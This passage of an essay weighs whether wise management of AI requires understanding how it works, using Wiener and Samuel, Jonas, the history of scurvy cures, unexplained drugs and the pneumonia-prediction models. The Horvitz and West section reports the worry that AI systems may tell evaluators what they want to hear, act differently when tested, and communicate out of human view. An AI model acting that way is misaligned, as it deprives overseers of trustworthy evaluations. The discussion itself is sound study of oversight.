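Wiener praises Admiral Nelson for judging his enemies by their record in battle, and he thinks a chess player may reasonably judge an opponent the same way. A record is a less reliable guide to a learning machine, since tricks that used to beat it may stop working. For some uses there is no record at all. Wiener expected that people would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. Its designers would have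 to use war games, and if the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country.

This is the best case for the premise that judging an AI system requires knowing how it works. Wiener's discussion of games offers another small example in its favor. The checkers program was clumsy near the end of a game, when few pieces remained. People could see that by watching it play, but Wiener knew the cause: the program used the same scoring throughout, although the task had changed from attacking pieces to moving into position. Knowing this let him predict that chess would be harder for such programs, because chess openings and endings both differ greatly from the middle of the game.

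Still, an example where understanding helps does not prove that wise management requires it. People can also slow a machine down, give it less to decide, or make its actions reversible, each of which gives them more time to learn from what it does. If understanding has to keep pace with performance, people can also meet that requirement by limiting performance.

Understanding a machine "in step" with its growing abilities also differs from understanding it "first". Samuel learned that his program had trouble finishing games by running it, so he could hardly have followed a rule to understand everything it would do before he switched it on. Wiener's requirement allows people to learn from a machine as they gradually increase what it can do. By that standard, a developer is at fault if its systems grow more powerful each year while knowledge of them lags further behind, which is also what Amodei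 fears in his case for looking inside models.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* on September 16, 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces passages in which he insists that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. He says that unless it malfunctions, a machine puts out only what people have put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He writes that believing otherwise means believing either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

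The point about will answers part of Wiener's article. Wiener compares intelligent machines to educated Greek slaves, who must often have dominated less intelligent Roman masters, and he takes seriously the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would come to rule people. A slave has wishes of his own, and Arthur Samuel could fairly say that nothing in a checkers program corresponds to them.

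The argument about control does not depend on will, however. Wiener illustrates it with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he doesn't know the words that would stop it. The broom has no will of its own. In "The Monkey's Paw", which Wiener also retells, a man wishes for £200 on a magic charm and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener chose these stories because the magic in them follows instructions exactly, and a machine that does the same can cause harm.

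Samuel's program makes his claim about intentions less reassuring than he meant it to be. If he had entered the wrong sign for the value of pieces, the program would have followed his instructions and worked against his purpose. Its goal came from the programmer, but a programmer can write down something other than what he wants. Wiener advised being quite sure that the purpose put into a machine is the one people really desire, at least when they can't stop the machine in time.

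The claim that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in is true in the sense that Samuel wrote the rules by which the program changed its weights. But he did not choose the weights it ended up with, and his 1959 paper presents this as the achievement. In *God and Golem*, Wiener granted that the designer had built in the program's unexpected intelligence, but denied that the designer had therefore foreseen all of its new habits. The necessity claim is about foresight, so Wiener's argument is stronger on this point. None of Samuel's points addresses Wiener's observation that machines work too fast for people to correct them in time.

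Samuel did not change his mind. In comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later attitude to automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified", since computers had greatly benefited people. By then Samuel had two more decades of evidence, but programmers had written most of that period's programs line by line, so it was weak evidence about machines that learn. Samuel also believed that Wiener's followers were blaming computers for human failings. Wiener might have agreed that the failings were human. He said in a U.S. News & World Report interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that the danger of machines getting the upper hand was essentially "intellectual laziness", because some people did not realize what machines can and cannot do.

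### Jonas and the duty to know

Wiener ends his article by advising scientists that, although they may believe incomplete knowledge is better than none, it does not follow that people should always use their new powers as fast as they can. Jonas (1973), in *Technology and Responsibility*, supports a similar view with the moral argument that people have a duty to know, whereas Wiener argues that they need understanding to keep control.

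According to Jonas, earlier ethics held that people did not need to be experts to act well. Immanuel Kant thought that ordinary people need no science or philosophy to know how to be honest and good. Aristotle required more experience and judgment, but even he was concerned with how to act toward the people at hand, which Jonas says "has nothing to do with the science of things". Such knowledge was enough, Jonas argues, because the effects of an action were close by and soon over, and people could do little harm at a distance. Nobody blamed them for the distant, unintended results of a well-considered and well-meant act.

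He exaggerates the contrast a little. A ship's captain in Kant's time could drown a hundred passengers through ignorance of navigation, and people would have blamed him for it. But the captain could learn from earlier voyages, and the sea stayed the same however many ships crossed it. Jonas thinks the effects of modern technology, by contrast, spread around the world and far into the future, and that people often cannot reverse them. The effects also add up, so each generation acts in conditions the previous one has changed. He says the lessons of experience are "powerless" in such unprecedented situations.

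Knowledge therefore becomes "a prime duty", and it must be in proportion to what people's actions can cause. On this principle, how much a manager of AI needs to know depends on how far their decisions reach. A director who tries out a triage system on one ward for a month needs to know much less than a company that releases a model to hundreds of millions of people. This makes more sense than a single standard for everyone who manages AI. But people have to estimate an action's reach before they can tell how much they need to know about it, and Jonas himself warns that the beginnings of distant dangers "seem mostly innocent in their smallness".

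Jonas mainly has in mind knowledge of effects. He complains that people's ability to predict what a technology will do to the world lags behind the technical knowledge that gives them the power to act. More technical knowledge alone would widen this gap. One of his examples is research that might slow or stop aging. Even if a biologist understood aging completely and could prevent it, people could not work out from that understanding alone who should get the treatment, or what a society would be like if it had to have far fewer children to make room for the old.

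So Jonas supports the demand for knowledge more than the demand to know how machines work. His argument also fits the personal reading poorly. He says the new imperative "addresses itself to public policy rather than private conduct", because the dangers come from what people do together. A minister could fulfill it by setting up institutions to investigate the effects of AI and acting on what they find.

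Jonas then admits that the duty cannot be met in full, since no one can predict effects on this scale. He concludes that people also have a duty to recognize their ignorance, which he calls the other side of the duty to know, and that ignorance of the ultimate consequences becomes "itself a reason for responsible restraint". He thinks humility, once appropriate because people had little power, is now appropriate because their power exceeds their ability to foresee its results or judge them.

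This brings him close to the deployment reading. If the knowledge does not exist, nobody can meet the duty by studying harder, but a society can still hold back. Socrates thought it better to recognize his ignorance than to share the craftsmen's confidence. Jonas adds that people who recognize their ignorance about a powerful technology should let that ignorance limit how they use it.

Jonas does not fully endorse the deployment reading, for two reasons. First, he calls restraint "the second best to the possession of wisdom itself", whereas the deployment reading treats holding back as the wise choice. He argues that technology now forces people to make choices that require supreme wisdom, which they do not have, so restraint is the responsible course. Second, he writes of restraint rather than a ban, and restraint can mean a small trial, a slower release or a narrower use.

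His reason for restraint is also much stronger for some decisions than for others. He was thinking of damage to the whole biosphere and changes to human nature, where people could lose something they can never get back. The director's month-long trial carries no such risk. A company releasing a powerful open-weight model, which it can't recall, has more reason to take him seriously.

Jonas ends the essay by saying he is stuck. Science has given people new powers and, in his view, also undermined their belief in objective values, so they know less than ever what the powers are for. He adds that democratic governments answer to people now alive, while the future people who will live with the consequences have no vote. Knowing more about how machines work would solve neither problem.

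### Horvitz and West on present systems

In June 2026 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, raised the same worry in a *Science* editorial. They see a "narrowing window to understand AI", according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up*. Liu (2026), a Chinese news report titled *《科学》：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解*, describes the three trends behind their concern.

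AI systems increasingly design and improve other AI systems. The resulting systems perform better, but people may be unable to follow how they were improved. Samuel did not choose his program's final weights, but he wrote the procedure that produced them, and the developers of language models have likewise known what they trained a model to do. If AI systems take over that work, people could lose design knowledge as well as mechanism knowledge, which would extend Wiener's argument.

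Horvitz and West also worry that AI systems increasingly interact with one another in large groups, whose communication may drift away from human language and reasoning. A hospital could test its triage system thoroughly and still be surprised by what happens when the system exchanges messages with the software that assigns beds.

They also worry that AI systems are learning about people faster than people are learning about AI. According to TechRadar, they think AI can model human fear, uncertainty and the need to belong. A system that predicts people well may tell them what they expect to hear instead of what is true, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on knowledge of how it behaves. *Microsoft warns that understanding of AI may be slipping* explains that future systems could learn to give evaluators the answers they are looking for. Samuel's program had no information about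 its opponent beyond the moves, so he could at least trust that it was not playing differently because he was testing it.

An editorial can only point to these trends, and researchers would have to measure how much each one reduces people's understanding. Horvitz and West's recommendations are also more moderate than their warning might suggest. They want developers to supplement standard tests with more realistic assessments, which would improve behavior knowledge. They say that monitoring what AI systems do is far from enough, because people also need to see how the systems reshape human goals and judgment, which is knowledge of effects. They want people to put human understanding first as they make AI more capable, and to remain able and willing to question, check and steer it.

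Willingness to understand AI matters as much as the ability to do so. Horvitz and West fear that people "will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI", which is close to Wiener's warning about intellectual laziness. Nurses in the hospital might stop questioning the triage system after a year in which it was nearly always right. An engineer who could explain every step of its reasoning would then be of little help, because nobody would think to ask.

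## Scurvy and the use of a cure nobody could explain

Wiener and Jonas warned of harms that mostly lay in the future. Medicine has a long record of people relying on treatments that work without knowing why. Scurvy is a useful case because the British navy handled its cure well in 1795 and badly around 1860, and did not know how it worked at either date.

Scurvy makes the gums swell, the teeth loosen and the legs blacken, and it can kill. People get it when they go for months without vitamin C, which human bodies cannot make. Commodore George Anson left for the South Seas in 1740 with eight ships and 1,854 men. He came back with one ship and 188 men, and most of the others had died of scurvy, according to *A brief history of vitamin C and its deficiency, scurvy* (Hemilä, 2022).

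### Lemon juice in the navy

On 20 May 1747 James Lind, the surgeon of HMS *Salisbury*, picked twelve sailors with scurvy whose cases were as similar as he could find. He kept them in one place on the same diet and gave each pair a different treatment. Harriette Chick quotes his list in *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin*: cider, "elixir vitriol" (a preparation of sulfuric acid), vinegar, seawater, a paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients, or two oranges and a lemon a day. The fruit ran out after six days. By then one of the two men eating it was fit for duty, and the other had recovered so well that Lind made him nurse to the rest.

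Lind gave citrus to only two men, and there are other reasons not to make too much of his trial. Earlier writers had already recommended citrus, so Hughes, in *James Lind and the cure of scurvy*, thinks Lind's real contribution was the controlled method. Sutton (2003), in *Putrid gums and 'Dead Men's Cloaths'*, found in the ship's papers that the muster roll showed almost no sickness until the *Salisbury* returned to Plymouth, which is hard to reconcile with Lind's account. But the trial's result agreed with what sailors had been reporting since Vasco da Gama's voyage of 1497.

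Lind did not know why the fruit worked. The historian Ulrich Tröhler notes in a commentary for the James Lind Library that Lind gave no reason for his choice of treatments. Lind wrongly blamed scurvy mainly on moist air, and he rejected the physician Bachstrom's correct view, written in 1734, that it came from a lack of fresh vegetable food. Lind objected that ancient cities had survived months of siege without vegetables, yet no ancient writer described scurvy there.

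Lind did not know why his cure worked, and this soon caused a problem. Fresh fruit did not keep at sea, so he recommended heating the juice for several hours to make a concentrate, which he called "rob". He didn't realize that heating ruined the cure by destroying much of the vitamin C. Later observers found no evidence that the rob helped.

The navy took more than forty years to adopt lemon juice. Captain James Cook's voyages added to the delay, because Cook used many remedies at once, lost nobody to scurvy on his second voyage and gave much of the credit to a malt drink. Better evidence came in 1794, when HMS *Suffolk* sailed to Madras with two-thirds of an ounce of lemon juice a day for each sailor. Chick reports that the crew stayed free of scurvy throughout the 23-week voyage. (Tröhler dates the voyage to 1793 and says it lasted nineteen weeks.) In 1795 the Admiralty agreed to issue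 lemon juice regularly, at one ounce a day after two weeks at sea. The naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780, but only two from 1806 to 1810.

The Admiralty's 1795 decision counts against the general principle behind the necessity claim, that nobody can wisely manage a thing without knowing how it works. The Admiralty had evidence from the *Suffolk*'s voyage and naval surgeons' figures from whole fleets, so the decision was not a lucky guess. It had strong behavior knowledge of lemon juice but no mechanism knowledge.

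### The switch to limes

Around 1860 the Admiralty began buying West Indian limes instead of Mediterranean lemons. According to the blog Idle Words (2010), this seemed sensible because the limes came from British plantations, people used "lemon" and "lime" loosely for both fruits, and many believed that acid cured scurvy, so a sourer fruit should work better. The juice stood in open tanks and passed through copper tubing, and both air and copper break down vitamin C.

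In *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons*, Chick, Hume, Skelton and colleagues (1918) tested lime and lemon juice on animals. Fresh lime juice was about a quarter as potent as fresh lemon juice, and preserved lime juice was useless against scurvy.

For about fifteen years nobody noticed that lime juice did not reliably prevent scurvy, because the disease takes four to eight months to appear on a bad diet, and with steamships, sailors rarely went that long without fresh food. In 1875 George Nares led two ships toward the North Pole. In one sledging party, men fell ill within days of leaving the ship, and within five weeks half of them were sick. Several members of the expedition died. Some men who stayed on board and took their lime juice every day also got scurvy.

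An Admiralty committee investigated and blamed Nares for sending out the sledges without lime juice, according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, for June 1877. Nares did not accept this, and the polar history site Freeze Frame says that diaries from the expedition mention lime juice on the sledges. In another debate on the outbreak, recorded in Hansard's *Navy Report of the Arctic Committee*, a speaker said that scurvy had almost ceased in the navy since the introduction of lime juice. But lemons had caused that decline, and the navy was still trusting lime juice because of it.

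After more failures, doctors began to doubt the juice itself. On an expedition to Franz Josef Land that began in 1894, the people who ate fresh polar bear stayed healthy. The crew who remained on the ship preferred salted and tinned meat and took lime juice under a doctor's supervision. They got scurvy, and two of them died. The doctor, Reginald Koettlitz, concluded that scurvy was a form of poisoning by slightly tainted meat and that the benefit of remedies like lime juice was a delusion. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), a medical article, called the old belief in vegetable food and lime juice an "article of medical faith".

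Koettlitz then went to the Antarctic with Robert Falcon Scott, whose medical staff inspected every tin of food. Scurvy broke out anyway, and fresh seal meat and home-grown cress cured it. Scott wanted to take seal meat on his next sledge journey, but it was heavy, so he had it boiled repeatedly to remove the water. This destroyed the vitamin C, and all three men on the journey developed symptoms. Scott had made the same mistake as Lind, altering a cure without knowing which part of it was effective.

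Scott's rations for the South Pole in 1911 contained no vitamin C either. Chick had little doubt that Scott and his companions had scurvy when they died on the way back, though historians dispute this.

Meanwhile the disease had appeared among babies in prosperous homes. Parents and dairies had started heating cow's milk to kill germs, which made it safer, but as they became better at it, more infants got scurvy.

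### How people found vitamin C

The breakthrough came from research on "ship beriberi", another disease of sailors, which the Norwegian government had asked the scientist Axel Holst to investigate. In 1907 Holst and Theodor Frölich fed guinea pigs nothing but grain, and the animals developed what looked like scurvy. The choice of guinea pigs was lucky, because nearly all other mammals make their own vitamin C and would not have got the disease. Researchers could now use guinea pigs to measure how well any food prevented scurvy.

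In 1928 Albert Szent-Györgyi isolated a sugar-like substance from adrenal glands and citrus fruit. He wasn't looking for a vitamin, and he knew so little about the substance that he proposed calling it "ignose", which his editor refused to print. By 1932 he had shown that it cured scurvy in guinea pigs. Guly (2011) writes in *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration* that most people had accepted the vitamin explanation by about 1920, but that some did not accept it until researchers had isolated the vitamin.

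### The argument from changed conditions

The history of scurvy supports a general point about regularities. A record of success shows that something worked in the conditions that people have already met. It usually fits several explanations, and these can disagree about what will happen when the conditions change. In 1860 the navy's record with lemon juice fitted at least three explanations of why the juice worked:

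| What cures scurvy | Vinegar | Heated lemon juice | Stored lime juice | Fresh bear meat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acid | Works | Works | Works | Fails |
| A durable substance found only in citrus fruit | Fails | Works | Works | Fails |
| A fragile substance found in many fresh foods | Fails | Does little | Fails | Works |
| What people observed | Failed | Did little | Failed | Worked |

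All three explanations predict that fresh lemon juice will work, so the good health of crews who drank it could not have shown which was right. Someone who knew that the third was true could have warned the Admiralty about limes, copper pipes and open tanks before any ship sailed. So people who know how a cure works can tell which changes to it are dangerous.

A hospital that uses an AI triage system faces the same problem. Suppose the system has worked well for a year on notes that nurses type, and the hospital now wants nurses to dictate them. The notes will be longer and contain different mistakes. The change may be harmless, or it may be like the switch from lemons to limes, and the director can't tell which from a year of good results with typed notes.

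But the navy's ignorance of the mechanism can't fully explain what went wrong, because the Admiralty was just as ignorant in 1795, when it chose well. In 1860 it lacked what it had in 1795, which was evidence about the juice it was going to issue. By then it also had evidence against the acid theory. One of Lind's pairs had taken sulfuric acid and another vinegar, and BlueSci's *Forgotten Knowledge* notes that Lind saw that acids alone were not enough. Relying on a false theory of the mechanism left the Admiralty worse off than having no theory would have.

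Even a little knowledge of the mechanism would have helped. It would have been enough to know that the cure depended on something that heat, air and copper destroy, without knowing what vitamin C does inside a cell. In the eighteenth century a doctor named Cockburn objected to a plan to supply the navy with dried spinach, because he thought adding water could not restore the juices lost in drying. His reasoning was crude, but he was right. An Austrian army had already relied on dried herbs against scurvy, and thousands of soldiers had died.

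### Would more testing have caught the failure?

One could reply that the navy should have kept testing. It could have repeated Lind's trial, giving lemons to one group and limes to another. Scurvy takes months to develop but only days to cure, so a few weeks might have been enough. The disease was still common on merchant ships, so there were plenty of patients. On this view, the navy needed better knowledge of what each fruit did, and it could have had it almost seventy years before anyone isolated vitamin C.

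This reply is largely right, and later work supports it. In 1918, Chick and her colleagues showed through animal experiments that lime juice was weak against scurvy, fourteen years before Szent-Györgyi's substance cured a guinea pig. One of them, Alice Henderson Smith, also found in Admiralty records that an 1850 expedition had carried lemon juice and stayed largely free of scurvy through two hard years in the Arctic, while Nares had carried lime juice. Both pieces of work depended on the idea that scurvy came from something missing in the diet, but neither required knowing what it was.

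Still, watching for trouble would not have been enough. The navy's surgeons would have reported any outbreak, but for fifteen years the reports were good because the voyages were short. A test has to be at least as hard as the conditions in which people will depend on the result, and someone has to know what makes conditions hard, which for scurvy was the number of months without fresh food.

It is also hard to know when to test again. Repeating the trial after every change would have been impractical, because the navy changed its suppliers, casks, bottles and pipes all the time, and nobody would have run a trial over a length of copper tubing. People test the changes they suspect, and what they suspect depends on how they think the thing works. The defender of the necessity claim is right about this, but it shows only that knowing the mechanism helps a manager decide what to test, not that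 no one can manage wisely without it. A manager who lacks that knowledge can partly make up for it by changing fewer things and testing more of the changes.

### Drugs that nobody can explain

Medicine still uses drugs that nobody can explain. In *Intellectual Debt*, the law and technology scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022) quotes the label of modafinil, a drug sold as Provigil that keeps people awake: "The mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown." A drug can pass heavy scrutiny without an explanation because companies find drugs largely by trial and error, first in animals and then in people, and regulators approve them on the results. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, and an explanation of how it works followed in 1995.

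Scherer (2017), in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, treats the use of unexplained medicines as a model for AI. Edward Jenner was vaccinating people against smallpox in the 1790s, before anyone had discovered viruses, when the leading theory blamed disease on bad-smelling fumes. Scherer argues that society long ago accepted drugs it does not understand and manages the risk by requiring thorough tests before sale. He therefore opposes a ban on opaque AI and expects courts to require more testing of it than of earlier software.

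Zittrain is more worried. He calls the gap between knowing that something works and knowing why "intellectual debt", because people get the benefit first and the explanation later. He says that only a "consummate pedant" would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody could explain it, but he thinks the debt carries risks. The first, which scurvy illustrates, is that people who can't explain a system can't easily predict how it will handle unusual situations. For example, students at MIT changed a photo of a cat in ways that no person would notice, and Google's image recognition software identified it as guacamole with complete confidence.

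Zittrain also thinks the debt grows when unexplained systems interact. His first example is two Amazon booksellers who used simple pricing rules. One always charged 99.83% of the other's price, and the other charged 127.059% of the first's. Each rule makes sense on its own, but together they multiply the price by about 1.27 in every round. A book that started at $50 would pass $1.7 million after 44 rounds. The cheaper seller was asking roughly that much for a used book about flies when a biologist noticed it.

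Anyone who knew both rules could have predicted this. With machine learning there may be no short rule to read, so people have to look for bad combinations by trying them, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. Ten drugs, for example, can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and twenty can form more than a million. Zittrain says that in practice people discover harmful drug interactions after the drugs are on the market. He expects the same problem to spread to every field that uses machine learning, as systems take in one another's output.

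The booksellers also show that understanding each system is not enough. Scherer makes this point about the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading briefly wiped more than $1 trillion from American share indexes. As far as he knows, the designers understood their own algorithms, but nobody could predict how the algorithms would affect one another.

Zittrain proposes a "balance sheet" for intellectual debt, a record of where people rely on answers that nobody can explain. Researchers could then look for explanations where the debt is most dangerous. Explaining an AI that makes health recommendations should be a high priority, while one that invents pizza toppings can stay unexplained. Companies keep much of the necessary information secret, so he suggests that the data and algorithms of systems in wide public use should go into escrow, or to universities that can study them.

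This would have helped the navy, because an entry reading "lemon juice prevents scurvy, reason unknown" might have made an official in 1860 hesitate before buying a different fruit. It's less clear how much escrow would achieve with a large language model, since researchers who have a complete copy of one still can't explain most of what it does. They could at least test it independently. Zittrain's proposal also differs greatly from the deployment reading, because the balance sheet is meant for people who will go on using things they can't explain.

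### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Developers of both drugs and AI models find what works by trial and error and often can't explain it afterward. AI is easier to study in one respect, because researchers can run many tests without hurting anyone. Lind tested scurvy treatments on twelve sailors and had only enough fruit for six days. A hospital can test a triage system on ten thousand invented patients in an afternoon, then change one word in each note and run them all again.

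But a drug trial stays useful because the drug and the human body stay much the same. Oranges would cure scurvy today for the same reason they did in 1747, and modafinil tablets made this year contain the same molecule as those in the original trials. AI companies, however, replace their models within months. By the time a two-year study shows that a triage system is safe, the company may no longer sell the version tested. The director would then be relying, as the Admiralty was in 1877, on the record of a different product. A hospital can insist on keeping the version it tested, but it then misses any corrections in the new one.

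Drugs also have narrow uses. A label gives the dose, the condition the drug treats and who should not take it, and a pill has no effect until someone takes it. A general-purpose language model accepts any text from anyone, including people trying to make it fail, and if it can send messages or change records, its mistakes spread beyond the person using it. Scherer himself doubts that approval in the style of the US Food and Drug Administration would be practical or effective for such a complex digital technology. The comparison works better for the triage system, provided that it reads only nurses' notes and can only flag patients for a second look. Each further task the hospital gives it, such as answering patients' questions or ordering tests, creates conditions that the original trial did not cover.

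## The pneumonia model and whether testing can replace understanding

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions built models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The most accurate was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because they could not tell what it had learned. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount the decision in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The case bears on whether people can judge a system without knowing how it works, because the researchers had good test results for the network and still thought it too risky.

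### What the models learned

Hospitals wanted to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. This would save money and protect low-risk patients from catching infections in the hospital.

The researchers compared the models by AUC. If you randomly pick one patient who died and one who survived, the AUC is the chance that the model gave the higher risk to the one who died. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one dataset, the neural network scored 0.86. Logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted features much as Samuel's checkers program did, scored 0.77. On another dataset, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

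The researchers also tried a method that produces rules people can read. It was less accurate than the network, but they noticed that one of its rules gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, yet the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that had been keeping them alive.

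The researchers were sure that the neural network had learned the same thing, since it was trained on the same kind of data. They knew several ways to fix this, such as removing asthma from the data, but they rejected the network because they didn't know what else needed fixing. For instance, if pregnant women had also received extra care, the network might have learned to send them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

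So the researchers inferred that the neural network had the error because they found it in a different model, not because they looked inside the network.

### Would testing have found the error?

Researchers usually test a model on records kept out of its training, but that would not have helped here. The asthmatic patients in the test records had also received intensive care, and most of them had survived, so a model that rated them as low-risk would have scored better. More records from the same hospitals would only have made the mistake look better supported. The test would have rewarded a weakness, which is worse than failing to reveal one, as the navy's good record with lime juice did.

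Another kind of test could have worked. Someone could have changed only the asthma entry in a patient's record and checked whether the network's estimate of the risk fell. This requires running the network but not understanding its internal processes. The second dataset described each patient by 46 features, so a researcher could have checked every feature this way, and even all 1,035 pairs of features. A doctor would still have had to judge which results made no medical sense.

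This is harder to do for a triage system that reads nurses' notes, because the notes can vary in more ways than anyone could test. As with the navy's copper pipes, people would test only the changes they already suspected might matter.

### A model that people can read and edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset with a newer method. The dataset contained 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) had died. They trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

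Their preferred model gives each feature a graph that shows how many points it adds to or subtracts from a patient's risk score. Ten more graphs cover pairs of features, such as age and cancer. The model adds up the points and converts the total into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−score). A score of −2.2 means a 10% risk of death. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise that patient's score to at least −1.2 and the risk to at least 23%.

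Caruana and colleagues compared this model with others on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Can people read it? | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| One graph per feature | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Graphs for features and pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
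| Random forest (many decision trees) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (trees that correct one another) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The readable model was the most accurate on pneumonia and nearly tied for first on readmission. It learned the asthma pattern again, but a doctor could remove the pattern by deleting or redrawing one graph.

The graphs also revealed problems that the researchers in the 1990s had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. This is good evidence that the 1990s team was right to worry about other hidden errors. But that team also had readable models and did not notice these patterns, so a readable model does not ensure that anyone will spot its errors.

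Reading a model also doesn't explain why its patterns occur. In the pneumonia model, the risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. Perhaps people lost touch with their doctors when they retired, or doctors treated patients over 85 differently, or the second jump was an accident of the data. Caruana and colleagues warn that their graphs show correlations, which may not be causal. The readmission model has more than 4,000 graphs, far too many for anyone to read as a whole, so they show the six that matter most for a particular patient.

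In a later talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model trained on a million patients with an AUC of 0.95. He said it was not safe to use, because a human expert must first be able to understand and edit it. The pneumonia case supports a weaker claim. It shows that accuracy on old records is not enough to show that a model is safe, but better tests could also have revealed some of the errors.

### Rudin's case against black boxes

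In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues for models that people can understand. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for people to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. When data is made up of meaningful features, such as age or blood pressure, she argues that there is often no significant difference in accuracy between complex and simpler models, although many people accept black boxes because they think complexity improves accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped more, because it let the team find and correct mistakes in the data.

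Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, but a model with three rules did about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. The three-rule model predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, and for anyone with more than three earlier offenses.

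The short model also leaves less room for clerical errors. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. A judge who reads the three rules can also see that they ignore how serious the current crime is. COMPAS ignores it as well, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

A common alternative is to keep the black box and build a second model to explain it. Rudin objects that such explanations can't be completely faithful, because a perfect one would make the original model unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, the user can't tell which cases fall in the other 10%.

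*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) answers that doctors' explanations of their own judgments often don't match how they reached them either, yet people rely on those explanations. It cites a study in which radiologists using AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the software highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced it. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if the input changed, which is a form of understanding even if the explanation is inexact. But the paper also mentions an experiment in which explanation methods produced reassuring accounts of untrained models, so a sensible-sounding explanation is not evidence that the system works.

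Rudin concludes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. This rule is more modest than the deployment reading of the necessity claim, which would forbid the black box even where no such model exists. Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but had mostly worked with structured data. The director's triage system has to interpret ordinary language, which no set of three rules can do. The hospital could still ask whether a short checklist of age, pulse and breathing rate would sort patients just as well.

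### London's reply

Rudin's rule does not cover the first of the pneumonia datasets, where the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. If a hospital gives up that much accuracy for readability, it will misjudge more patients. The philosopher Alex John London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes this passage to answer it.

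London argues that medicine often has better evidence that a treatment works than for any theory of why it works, and cites lithium as another drug that nobody can fully explain. Mistaken theories have also harmed patients. For a long time, surgeons removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Doctors also cannot always say how they weigh a patient's age, sex and other illnesses, so replacing a machine with a doctor does not remove opacity.

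London says that the pneumonia models correctly predicted who would die given the usual care, and that asthmatic patients who received that care really were at lower risk. The mistake would have been to use this prediction to decide who should get the care. London's remedy is for people to work out what they can learn from a dataset, test the system for a specific use and then allow only that use, as with a drug.

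This diagnosis seems right, but following the advice takes design knowledge as well as test scores. Someone has to know that the records describe patients after treatment and that doctors treated asthmatic patients differently. London has therefore shown that a hospital can do without mechanism knowledge, but not that it can do without every kind of knowledge of how a system works. The researchers also asked about the data only because they could read a rule that looked strange.

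London also wants trials in real clinics before hospitals adopt a system. Whether a trial would have exposed the network's error depends on its design. If the network had made recommendations in the background while doctors treated patients as usual, they would have kept sending asthmatic patients to intensive care, most would have survived, and the network would have looked right again. If the network had decided who went home, the trial would have exposed the error, but patients might have died. The safest trial would have left the decisions to doctors and asked them to explain why whenever they disagreed with the network.

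*Data over dialogue* objects that an opaque system makes it harder for clinicians to check its output against their own knowledge and experience. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) similarly argues that a clinician needs sufficient reason to believe a system is trustworthy, and that opacity undermines this. Both focus more on the doctor with a patient than on the person who buys the software. A doctor who sees an asthmatic patient rated as low-risk can tell that the rating is odd, but without the model's reasons can't know whether it is based on something reassuring or is a mistake. Good average results may be enough for the director, but they do little to help the doctor decide whether to believe this rating.

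### What people cannot see in an opaque system

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the standard definition of epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if they do not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", the parts that matter for justifying the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person, given their nature, could never know them all. COMPAS is opaque to a judge only because a company keeps it secret, whereas a large neural network would stay opaque even if its owner published it.

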